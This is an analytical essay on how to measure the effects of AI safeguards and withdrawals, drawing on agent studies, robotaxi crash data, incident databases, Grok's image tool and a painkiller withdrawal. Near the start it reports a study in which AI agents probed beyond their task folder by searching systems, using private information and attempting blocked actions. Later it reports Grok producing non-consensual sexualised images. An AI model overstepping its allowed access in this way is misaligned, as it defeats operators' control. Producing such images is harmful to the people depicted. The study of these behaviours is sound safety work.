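Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, apply the methods of long-running health studies to AI. In a closed test environment, they gave 200 agents, built on nine models from five developers, the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order. They told the agents which files each task required, but neither encouraged nor forbade opening the other files in the task folder. The researchers call opening an unneeded file *curiosity*. The outcome they wanted to prevent is *probing*, or going beyond the task folder, for example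 by searching the system, using private information found there, or trying something the environment blocks.

Agents were curious in 834 of the 3,600 tasks and probed in 641. The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high for agents that had been curious earlier in the task as for those that had never been curious (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjustment for the model, the task and how far the agent had got. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avert about 25% of probing events (interval 5% to 38%).

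In a second cohort, 106 agents worked through 20 tasks each. Agents that had checked their data more often on earlier tasks gave fewer wrong or missing answers on the next one. Jiang and Colditz estimate that if every agent had checked as often as the top quarter did, there would have been 7% fewer such answers (interval 0% to 14%).

The agents' behaviour was not assigned to them, so neither figure measures the effect of a safeguard. Jiang and Colditz acknowledge that something unrecorded might make an agent both curious and prone to probing. They suggest that limiting which files an agent can open might prevent a quarter of probing events. But their definition of probing includes attempts at blocked actions, so if the extra files were locked, some attempts to open them out of curiosity could count as probing. Locking those files for a random half of the agents would test whether the limit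 reduces probing.

All 200 agents in the study finished, so there were no withdrawals. The protocol would have censored any agent that stopped early, for instance because of an outage. Within a task, follow-up ends the first time the agent probes, so five probing actions in one task count as one event. The agent is then at risk again in the next task. Nobody shut an agent down for probing, so the analysis doesn't require choosing between a total effect and a controlled direct effect.

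A company might well shut down an agent that searched its systems without permission. Only 72 of the 200 agents probed, in about nine tasks each on average. If an operator had shut down each of them after the first task in which it probed, the number of tasks with probing would have dropped from 641 to 72, an 89% reduction without any change in how the agents behave.

Under the protocol's definition, an analyst would code these shutdowns as censoring, even though an agent cannot probe after being shut down. The agents still running would increasingly be those that never probe. In the actual study, agents probed in 17% to 19% of tasks throughout. With shutdowns, the rate among running agents would have fallen over time, and a reader could easily have concluded that agents probe less as they gain experience.

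### Designing a randomised rollout

None of these studies assigned an AI safeguard at random. A developer who wanted to do so would first have to choose the unit of assignment. Withdrawal ends all of a customer's conversations at once, which counts against assigning conversations individually, despite the large sample they would provide.

Suppose the developer applies the third-incident rule and puts the filter on a random half of each customer's conversations. The filtered half will have half as many incidents as the other half, and both will stop on the same day. Filtering every conversation would reduce the incident count across all customers by only the 29% calculated earlier, because filtered deployments stay in service longer. Randomising by conversation therefore measures how much safer each conversation becomes, but the developer has to randomise whole customers to measure the effect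 of a full rollout under this rule.

A user whose request the filter blocks may also try again in a new, unfiltered conversation. Assigning each customer as a whole to one group prevents this, unless people can switch between customers' systems, as when doctors work at two hospitals. The developer could then assign whole regions, but there are fewer regions than customers, and they differ in ways unrelated to the safeguard. Akacha and colleagues mention that regional differences in hospital practice affected the results of TOPCAT, a heart failure trial. Regions may also differ in how readily customers report incidents, so the developer should balance the groups on past reporting.

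In the running example, a trial that assigned the filter by customer would need about 107 deployments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the filter's effect on the yearly incident count at the 5% significance level. Most of the noise comes from chance differences in how many high-risk deployments each group receives. If the developer could identify these deployments at launch, balance the groups on them and adjust for them in the analysis, the trial would in principle need less than a tenth as many deployments. Real deployments vary more than those in the example, so a real trial would need more.

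For every withdrawal, the developer should record the date, the number of incidents so far, who made the decision and why. A written rule, a manager's judgment, a customer's cancellation and a regulator's order can all end exposure, but a later analysis may need to treat them differently. Akacha and colleagues similarly had to decide how to handle cardiovascular deaths, other deaths and patients who stopped taking the drug. The records should also show when a customer turned off the filter but kept using the model.

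Val-HeFT was double-blind, so neither patients nor their doctors knew who was taking valsartan. Customers will often notice a filter, but the developer can hide which deployments have one from the managers who decide on withdrawals. Managers who know may tolerate more incidents from a deployment with a filter. The people who classify incidents shouldn't know which deployments have filters either.

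Follow-up should continue to month 12 even for customers whose deployment has ended. If the users of a pulled deployment move to another system, any count of harm to customers should include their incidents there. In the running example, the pull rule prevents more harm than the filter only if these users have fewer than 0.4 incidents a month on their next system, compared with 2 a month before. The developer would need the customers' agreement to collect this information, ideally before the trial starts.

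To study two safeguards, the developer can cross them in four arms: neither, the filter alone, the pull rule alone, and both. This design measures every combination directly and provides a simple test of whether the threat of withdrawal changes how customers behave. The pull rule withdraws nothing before the end of month 3, so any earlier difference in incidents between arms with and without the rule must be due to behaviour or chance.

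Analysts of four-arm trials often average a treatment's effect over both settings of the other treatment. Here the filter would avert 1.98 incidents on average, which is too high for a developer who keeps the pull rule (1.08) and too low for one who drops it (2.88). It is better to report all four arms separately.

The main objection to this design is the harm it allows. With 100 deployments in each arm, the two arms without the pull rule would have about 540 more incidents than they would with it. A developer that has already decided to keep the rule can avoid these extra incidents by applying it to every customer and randomising only the filter.

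### What random assignment secures

If the logs are complete and customers don't affect one another, random assignment is enough to estimate a safeguard's total effect on incidents and its effect on withdrawal. Neither estimate requires a model of why operators withdraw deployments.

Even in a perfectly conducted trial, estimating the controlled direct effect requires the additional assumptions described earlier, as does estimating separable effects from two arms. Randomisation also doesn't guarantee that the result applies to other customers, a later version of the model, or a different withdrawal rule.

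A trial can also be large enough to detect effects on common events but too small for rare ones. The EMA worried that companies would run smaller trials if they could count repeated admissions, and that these trials would provide too little information about deaths. Its example was a trial of the heart drug digoxin, which needed 6,800 patients to rule out an increase in mortality of more than 7%. Similarly, a few hundred deployments may be enough to detect that a filter halves common incidents, but would almost certainly not reveal that it had doubled the risk of a catastrophic failure from one deployment in 1,000 to two.

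## Incident rates of robotaxis and in public incident databases

Without a randomised trial, an analyst has to rely on the incidents and exposure recorded for systems in ordinary use. Data on robotaxis (driverless taxis) are unusually good. Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and must also report their annual mileage. For most other AI systems, nobody publishes exposure, and most recorded incidents come from news stories.

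### Cruise's suspension in California

In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the company suspended operations. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 793 DMV collision reports by company. Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none.

The mileage figures combine all companies, which drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024. The busiest month was August 2023, two months before the suspension, with 1.05 million miles. The figures don't show each company's share, so the table below uses invented numbers. Only Cruise's seven collisions a month and the statewide total of a million miles are close to the real numbers.

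| Per month | Before | After, if Cruise drove 400,000 of the miles | After, if Cruise drove 700,000 of the miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions statewide | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Collisions per million miles, statewide | 13 | 10 | 20 |
| Collisions per million miles, Cruise | 17.5 or 10 | No miles | No miles |
| Collisions per million miles, other companies | 10 or 20 | 10 | 20 |

The statewide count falls by 54% in both versions. If other companies don't drive more as a result, this is the suspension's total effect on robotaxi collisions. The statewide rate per mile, a pooled rate in service, falls by 23% in one version and rises by 54% in the other. Once Cruise stops driving, the statewide rate becomes the other companies' rate, so whether it rises or falls depends only on whether Cruise's rate had been lower or higher than theirs. The rates for each company show that no company's cars became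 safer.

Abraham and colleagues also used a method that detects abrupt changes in a series. It found one in Cruise's collisions at the time of the suspension, which they say confirms that interventions leave detectable breaks in mandatory data. But any company that took its cars off the road would produce the same break, however safe they were. The nearest break in the statewide series is in August 2023, two months before the suspension, though they think it probably reflects the suspension.

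The mileage comes from the companies' annual reports on test driving. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that California has had different reporting requirements for testing and for commercial service. When a company moves its cars from testing into paid service, their miles may drop out of the record. If their collisions stay in it, the rate per mile will rise even though the cars drive exactly as before.

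### Why crash reports cannot rank companies

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) counts 537 such crashes in NHTSA's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. It estimates that autonomous vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

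The size of that improvement is uncertain because no one measured the 2025 mileage directly. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it by dividing the miles announced by Waymo, the largest operator, by Waymo's share of the industry. For that share, they used the average of two figures, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 per million miles with the lower share and about 7.5 with the higher one. Both are below the 2024 rate, but the improvement could be from about 20% to 54%. Using a share of crash reports to estimate a share of miles also assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as other operators, which nobody has established.

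The same two percentages are not a sound basis for ranking companies. With 68% of the crashes and 49% of the miles, Waymo appears to have a crash rate 2.2 times that of its competitors. Lin and colleagues explain that such comparisons fail because companies differ in how much they learn about their own crashes, several reports can describe the same crash, and some companies drive in much harder conditions than others. A company that mostly runs trucks on highways, for example, will meet few cyclists. The DMV likewise says that its reports describe each company's activity and are not meant for comparing companies.

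Lin and colleagues add that the choice of denominator determines what an incident rate measures. Crashes per mile is a suitable measure for driving in general but a poor one for a hazard that cars meet only at certain times and places, as Waymo's difficulties with school buses in Austin, Texas, illustrate.

### Waymo and the school buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its stop signals on. Cameras on the buses record drivers who don't. In a letter of 20 November 2025, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, told Waymo that its robotaxis had illegally passed 19 buses since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five of these passes came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the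 car was still in the road.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The new release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, which caused some cars that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that they were in its way and drive on. Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, so some of the cars in the district's last five cases may not have had it yet. Waymo formally recalled the software in December, but no car left service because the recall consisted of the update it had already installed.

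The fault may not account for every pass. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, but the district had counted 19 passes by 20 November. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes a different failure on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Correcting the car's priorities would not have prevented this.

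Besides a better repair, the district had asked Waymo to stop service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped service at those times or planned to. A district spokesperson said that Waymo had refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

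| | Software repair | Requested restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with stopped school buses | Unchanged | Close to zero |
| Passes per encounter | Fewer, if the repair works | Unchanged |
| Total passes | Fewer, if the repair works | Close to zero |
| Passes per mile | Fewer, if the repair works | Fewer |
| Service lost | None | About 41 hours per school week |

The restriction would have had a large total effect however badly the cars behaved around buses, while the repair's effect depends on whether Waymo found the cause. Both would lower the incident rate per mile and so appear to make the cars safer. But the restriction would lower it only by removing the hours when a car could meet a school bus, as the ban in the running example lowered the rate by removing the riskier uses.

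Waymo has accepted restrictions for other faults. According to NHTSA, it limited freeway driving while it worked on a fault that let cars enter closed construction zones, and it tightened its weather restrictions after finding that its cars might drive into standing water.

### Counting encounters instead of miles

The right unit of exposure for the school bus problem is an encounter, meaning one car meeting one stopped bus with its signals on. NHTSA estimated that Waymo drove about two million miles a week across all its cities in late 2025. Most of those miles continue during school holidays, but encounters nearly stop. Passes of stopped buses per mile will therefore fall every summer, whether or not Waymo changes its software.

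Holidays affect even the first possible comparison of violation rates before and after the repair. By 23 January 2026, CBS News reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, about five more than the district had counted nine weeks earlier. That is about 0.55 a week, 63% below the earlier average of 1.5. If three of the nine weeks were holidays, the rate is about 0.8 per school week, only 45% below the earlier average. Even this smaller reduction could be due to chance, because if violations occurred independently at the old rate, six school weeks would have five or fewer about 10% of the time.

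Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company's cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country and do better than human drivers. He noted that human drivers in Austin had illegally passed stopped school buses more than 10,000 times a year before the district reduced the number. But human drivers meet far more buses. At 1.5 illegal passes a week, Waymo would have about 54 in a 36-week school year, or 0.5% of 10,000. If Waymo cars made up less than 0.5% of the vehicles meeting stopped buses in Austin, they illegally passed them at a higher rate per encounter than human drivers did. To settle this, Waymo would have to publish the number of encounters its cars had in Austin, and someone would have to estimate the number for human drivers.

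Such a comparison could easily go wrong. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the stopped bus on 12 January. An analyst who counted stopped buses instead of each time a car met one would record one encounter and six violations.

The passes continued after the recall. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that in January the district again asked Waymo to stay off the roads when school buses were running, and that schools in Atlanta, which had recorded nine passes since May 2025, had made a similar request.

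On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. It says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the repair. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). According to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, and opening an inquiry is not a finding that the repair failed.

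Neither statement shows whether the repair worked. NHTSA's "most" refers to the number of incidents, not their rate. On a typical US school calendar, about 13 school weeks fell between the start of the school year and the repair, and about 35 between the repair and the inquiry. Most of the incidents could therefore have happened after the repair even if the weekly number had dropped by 60%. If Waymo's driving also grew, incidents per encounter could have dropped further. The regulator, the district and the press were also watching more closely by then, so they may have missed fewer passes.

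Waymo's claim may be stronger evidence. There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, and at January's pace Austin alone would have had about 16 more passes in that time. But a pass doesn't always lead to a citation, and the earliest pass that Waymo attributes to the fault didn't. Without a count of encounters, outsiders also can't tell whether the cars now stop reliably or meet fewer buses.

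### News reports compared with mandatory reports

Most AI systems have no equivalent of the DMV's collision reports, so researchers turn to public databases such as the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose contributors mainly submit news articles. Abraham and colleagues tested how much can be learned from such a database by studying autonomous vehicles, for which they could compare its records with mandatory reports.

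Monthly AIID incidents and monthly DMV collisions were only weakly correlated over the 85 months ending in February 2025. The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Because news can be slow, the study also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, at two months, was 0.199 and still not statistically significant.

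They then sorted each month into one of six phases, which run from no known incidents, through rapid expansion, to incidents that are rare and under control. They applied the same rules to both sources separately. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062,$$

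where 1 would be perfect agreement. The AIID has at most four autonomous vehicle incidents in any month and none in more than half of them, so an analyst using it alone would have little to work with even if the press were unbiased.

Cruise is the clearest example of the bias. In the six months after its suspension, AIID incidents rose by 0.37 standard deviations, while Cruise's reported collisions nearly disappeared. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a surge in media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, and neither was the change after any of the other 16 events they examined. Still, an analyst relying on the database would have seen no sign that the suspension reduced collisions.

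Dividing by miles did not produce a clear trend either. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of AIID incidents per million autonomous miles fell by 0.023 a month. That would be a fall of about 1.1 over four years, which is large compared with the average of 1.67, but the monthly figures vary so much that the trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). Abraham and colleagues nevertheless say it suggests that growing use, rather than growing risk, accounts for the number of incidents. That is plausible, but this test doesn't establish it. The rate also counts incidents from outside California but only miles driven inside it.

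Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts, rather than a statistical model, should interpret the AIID. By reading its reports, they identified three turning points in California, all of them changes in exposure: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. To infer risk from these changes, they assume that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous. Waymo's August 2025 release is a counterexample, because this ordinary update introduced the school bus fault.

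Deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) are even harder to measure, because nobody records how often people make them. As a stand-in for exposure, Abraham and colleagues use the number of people who have bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They halve each bookmark's weight every two years. By this measure, risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The jump appears whether they set the half-life at 6, 12 or 24 months, but bookmarks measure interest in a tool rather than its use. They would be a particularly poor guide to the effect of a withdrawal, because people who had already copied a tool could keep using it after its developer deleted it.

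### Estimating harm when nobody records use

Mengesha and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Abraham paper, propose a simpler procedure for such cases. An analyst first writes a question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For Austin, the question might be, "Among Waymo cars that meet a stopped school bus with its signals on, how many pass it per school term?" The analyst therefore has to choose an exposure before counting anything.

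The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two consecutive periods, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues rank this evidence in four tiers:

1. Direct measurement, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as surveys and company statements.
3. A range estimated by experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

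The result gets the same confidence level as the weaker of the two estimates. AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms were not classified. In one industry report, breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by 40%. The number of failed attacks was unknown.

If both estimates are good enough, the analyst compares the change in exposure with the change in harm per unit of exposure and assigns one of four labels.

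| Label | Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat |

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is conversations in which people in the US turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a reply that encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. No one publishes the number of such conversations, so the researchers estimated it from partial sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied this share to the estimated number of US users of all chatbots. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they also estimated that about 60% of replies were unsatisfactory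 until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm count from matching AIID entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | Over 5,000 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's database | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Individual cases among those OECD entries | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
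| Harmful share of conversations at risk | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

The label is "mitigating" because exposure tripled while the harmful share fell by almost half. Anyone relying on database entries would have concluded that chatbots had become much more dangerous. The very large AIID figure comes almost entirely from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, the other about chatbot characters designed to promote harm. Removing duplicates and general articles reduced the OECD's count from 77 entries to three cases.

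Mengesha and colleagues call their confidence medium, and a simulation gave the "mitigating" label a probability of 59%. They calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of conversations at risk by the share of bad replies. The improvement in the last row therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results for its own models and on the assumption that competing chatbots improved at the same pace. OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so this assumption applies to a growing share of the total.

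The same assumption would hide the effects of displacement. Suppose OpenAI restricted these conversations and some users moved to a chatbot that handled them worse. The question covers all chatbots, so the exposure would correctly still include these users. But the estimate would apply OpenAI's share of bad replies to them, and the label could stay at "mitigating" while their risk increased.

### Which incidents reach a database

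Before an incident can appear in a public database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The database's maintainers then have to find the report and judge it relevant. According to Mengesha and colleagues, sudden and dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers are the most likely to appear. Slow or widely spread harms, such as those from a credit model that disadvantages certain neighbourhoods, rarely do.

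The databases also introduce distortions. The OECD's monitor automatically groups news articles in four-day windows, so it may count a story that returns to the news a month later as a new incident. The AIID relies on people to submit reports, and 123 named contributors account for 84% of its submissions.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals, since a bias that is equally strong in both periods cancels out. If the press reports 1% of incidents each year, a doubling in the database reflects a real doubling. But a withdrawal is news and can change how much the press reports. If coverage rose from 1% to 3% of incidents after a suspension that halved the true number, the database would show a 50% increase. Delays can also distort the trend, because reports on autonomous vehicles in the AIID appeared an average of 170 days after the incident. An analyst who sorts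 them by publication date will count many incidents from before the withdrawal as happening after it.

### A withdrawal can earn the "receding" label

Even with perfect records, readers could not tell from these labels whether a product had been withdrawn or made safer. In the running example, the pull rule withdraws the high-risk fifth of deployments at the end of month 3. The table compares the first three months with the next three under this rule and three alternatives, all starting at the same time.

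| Change at the end of month 3 | Months in service per deployment | Incidents per deployment | Incidents per month in service | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the high-risk fifth | 3 → 2.4 | 1.44 → 0.24 | 0.48 → 0.10 | Receding |
| Withdraw a random fifth | 3 → 2.4 | 1.44 → 1.15 | 0.48 → 0.48 | Concentrating |
| Withdraw a fifth, all low-risk | 3 → 2.4 | 1.44 → 1.38 | 0.48 → 0.58 | Concentrating |
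| Switch on the filter | 3 → 3 | 1.44 → 0.72 | 0.48 → 0.24 | Receding |

The pull rule and the filter get the same label, although only the filter makes any deployment safer. A withdrawal alone leads to the label "receding" only when the withdrawn systems had a higher incident rate than the rest. California would therefore have received that label after Cruise's suspension if Cruise had a higher collision rate than its competitors and those competitors kept driving as before.

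Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a receding trajectory may need no further intervention, and that the measures that came before it may be worth extending. That could be poor advice after the pull rule, because extending the rule would mean withdrawing low-risk deployments.

The label "concentrating" can mislead in the opposite direction. Mengesha and colleagues describe it as fewer people facing worse outcomes, but nobody's risk has changed in the two middle rows. They offer a version of the method that allows for uncertainty and treats a flat trend as unclassifiable. This version would remove the label from the random withdrawal but not from the low-risk withdrawal.

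An analyst can catch the error by calculating the rate only for systems that were in service throughout both periods. Under the pull rule, these are the low-risk deployments, and their rate stays at 0.1 a month. This check requires separate exposure figures for each system, which public databases don't have. It also fails if operators withdraw systems because of their incident counts. The remaining systems will then include some that had few incidents in the first period by chance, and the group's rate will tend to rise in the second even if the systems haven't changed.

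## Before-and-after studies of restricted and withdrawn products

When Cruise's cars stopped driving, their collisions stopped too. Most limits on AI products shut out only some users or uses, and people can often get the same thing elsewhere. If incidents fall after such a limit, the cause may be lower use, a safer product or a surge that was already fading, and incidents may have risen somewhere else.

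### Grok's image tool in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which also owns the social network X. Users on X could ask Grok's account to alter a photo that someone else had posted, and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and sometimes children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

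xAI then limited the tool twice. On 9 January it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, a step that Nolan (2026) describes in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. Five days later it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Thubron (2026), in *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people*.

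AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, looked at Grok's images before and after these limits. Its first report, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), used an AI model to classify 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. About 53% showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reported that the share was below 10% on 13 and 14 January.

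The block announced on 14 January can explain little of this fall, because AI Forensics collected its second sample on that day and the day before. On 14 January, Gold (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* that Grok had been responding differently for some days, even to subscribers. xAI seems to have changed the tool gradually between its two announcements. An analyst who started the "after" period on 14 January would count part of the safeguard's effect in the "before" period.

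### Splitting the count into volume and share

The number of harmful images is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{images in minimal attire} = \text{images posted} \times \text{share in minimal attire}.$$

AI Forensics measured the share before and after the paywall, but the total of 4.4 million images only runs to 8 January. Conger and colleagues say only that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics also found that verified users, who pay for a subscription, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards, which allows a rough estimate. If subscribers kept making as many images as before, the volume fell to 22% of its peak, or about 108,000 a day.

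| | Images a day | Share in minimal attire | Images in minimal attire a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 489,000 | 53% | 259,000 |
| Only the volume falls | 108,000 | 53% | 57,000 |
| Only the share falls | 489,000 | 10% | 49,000 |
| Both fall | 108,000 | 10% | 11,000 |

On these figures, the count fell by about 96%, or 248,000 images a day. As with the filter and the pull rule, the amount attributed to lower volume depends on the order in which the analyst applies the changes in volume and share. Lower volume accounts for 202,000 of the drop if the analyst applies it first, but only 38,000 if the analyst applies the fall in share first.

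The table is only an illustration. The 53% comes mostly from the week before the peak, and nobody has shown that subscribers kept up their earlier pace. Some may have stopped under public pressure, and other people may have subscribed to keep the tool.

A more serious problem with using the share to measure Grok's behavior is that the paywall changed who was asking. Suppose that in December minimal attire appeared in 10% of subscribers' images and 65% of everyone else's, for an overall share of 53%. Removing everyone else would then lower the share to 10% without any change in Grok's answers. But this may not be the whole explanation. In Gold's article, researchers at Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, said that Grok had begun to ignore some subscribers' requests and to answer others with toned-down images. AI Forensics evidently knew which users were verified, so it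 could settle the question by comparing subscribers' images from December and January.

The volume of images posted is no better as a measure of use, because a refused request produces no image. If users make 100 requests, 53 of them for minimal attire, and Grok refuses nine in ten of those 53, about 5 such images remain alongside the 47 others. The share of minimal-attire images falls to 10%, as it did on X, but the total volume also falls by almost half. An analyst who used images posted as the exposure would conclude that people had lost interest, even though every user was still making requests.

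Requests are the better unit of exposure. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned the Grok account and found that at least a quarter asked for an image, so outsiders can count requests on X. Dividing the number of images of undressed people by the number of requests for them, with a separate calculation for subscribers, would show how much safer Grok's responses had become.

### What each study counted as sexualised

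Other researchers got quite different estimates for the same weeks. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) put the share at 65%. Nolan cites a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found 85% over 24 hours.

| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Share |
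|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Realistic images of people in sexual situations, underwear, swimwear or similar | 65% |
| Oh | One day's output in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% |

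The fall to a later share of 10% would be 76% from the lowest of these figures and 88% from the highest. Only the 53% figure comes from the same organisation and category as the later share, and it gives a fall of about 81%.

The choice of definition also affects how well a safeguard appears to work. Conger and colleagues report that after the block, Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's definition would include the swimsuits, but a count of people in underwear and bikinis might not. When a developer blocks one kind of image and users switch to the most similar kind still allowed, a narrow definition will make the improvement look larger than it is.

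None of these shares measures how many images were non-consensual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the prompts or the original photos, and it says it can't tell how many people had agreed to their picture. A later machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, nevertheless describes all three million images as non-consensual.

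### Images made outside X

The limits applied only to the Grok account on X. When the paywall was introduced, people could still make images in the separate Grok app without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Thubron adds that free users could still edit images on X, through the desktop site or by pressing on a picture in the mobile app. The resulting images weren't posted as public replies from Grok, so a count of the account's posts would miss them.

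Dagens' *Despite controversies and restrictions, Grok still generates nonconsensual sexualized images* describes a test by nine Reuters journalists, who uploaded clothed photos of themselves and colleagues and asked Grok privately to sexualise them. In many prompts they said the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%), and with 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round five days later. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and Reuters said it could not tell whether xAI had changed anything.

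People kept using the routes that remained open. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. The same month, Bell's *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (2026) reported an estimate that sexual uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. It was October before the UK regulator Ofcom reported that the company, now called SpaceXAI, had stopped British users of the separate service from viewing, making or sharing pornographic content, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

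Some of this use was not displacement, because AI Forensics and Wired had already reported explicit images on Grok's website on 7 January, two days before the paywall. To measure how much use moved, an analyst would need the number of images made in the app and on the website before and after 9 January, which would have to come from the company.

A displaced image may also do less harm than the original would have. On X, Grok posted its pictures under the victim's own post, where her followers could see them. The same picture in a private chat reaches them only if someone shares it. Giving both pictures equal weight therefore understates the restriction's benefit.

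### Deaths from substitutes for a withdrawn painkiller

Medicine has better evidence on displacement, because health services record what people take instead. Co-proxamol was a common British painkiller whose lethal dose was not much higher than a normal one. From 1997 to 1999, it accounted for about a fifth of drug-poisoning suicides in England and Wales. In January 2005 the authorities announced that they would withdraw it by the end of 2007 and told doctors not to start new patients on it in the meantime.

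A 2009 study of those three years found fewer deaths from co-proxamol and no sign of more deaths from other painkillers. *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012) extended the record to 2010. It used an *interrupted time series*, which projects the earlier trend past an intervention and compares the projection with what happened, with 28 quarters of data from before the announcement and 24 from after it. The suicides in the table include deaths where the coroner left the intent open.

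| Average quarter, 2005–2010 | Projected without withdrawal | Estimated with withdrawal | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-proxamol prescriptions | 1,018,000 | 482,000 | −536,000 (−941,000 to −130,000) |
| Suicides with co-proxamol | 34 | 13 | −21 (−34 to −8) |
| Suicides with seven other painkillers | 38 | 42 | +4 (−8 to 16) |
| Suicides by any method | 1,129 | 1,140 | +11 (−81 to 104) |

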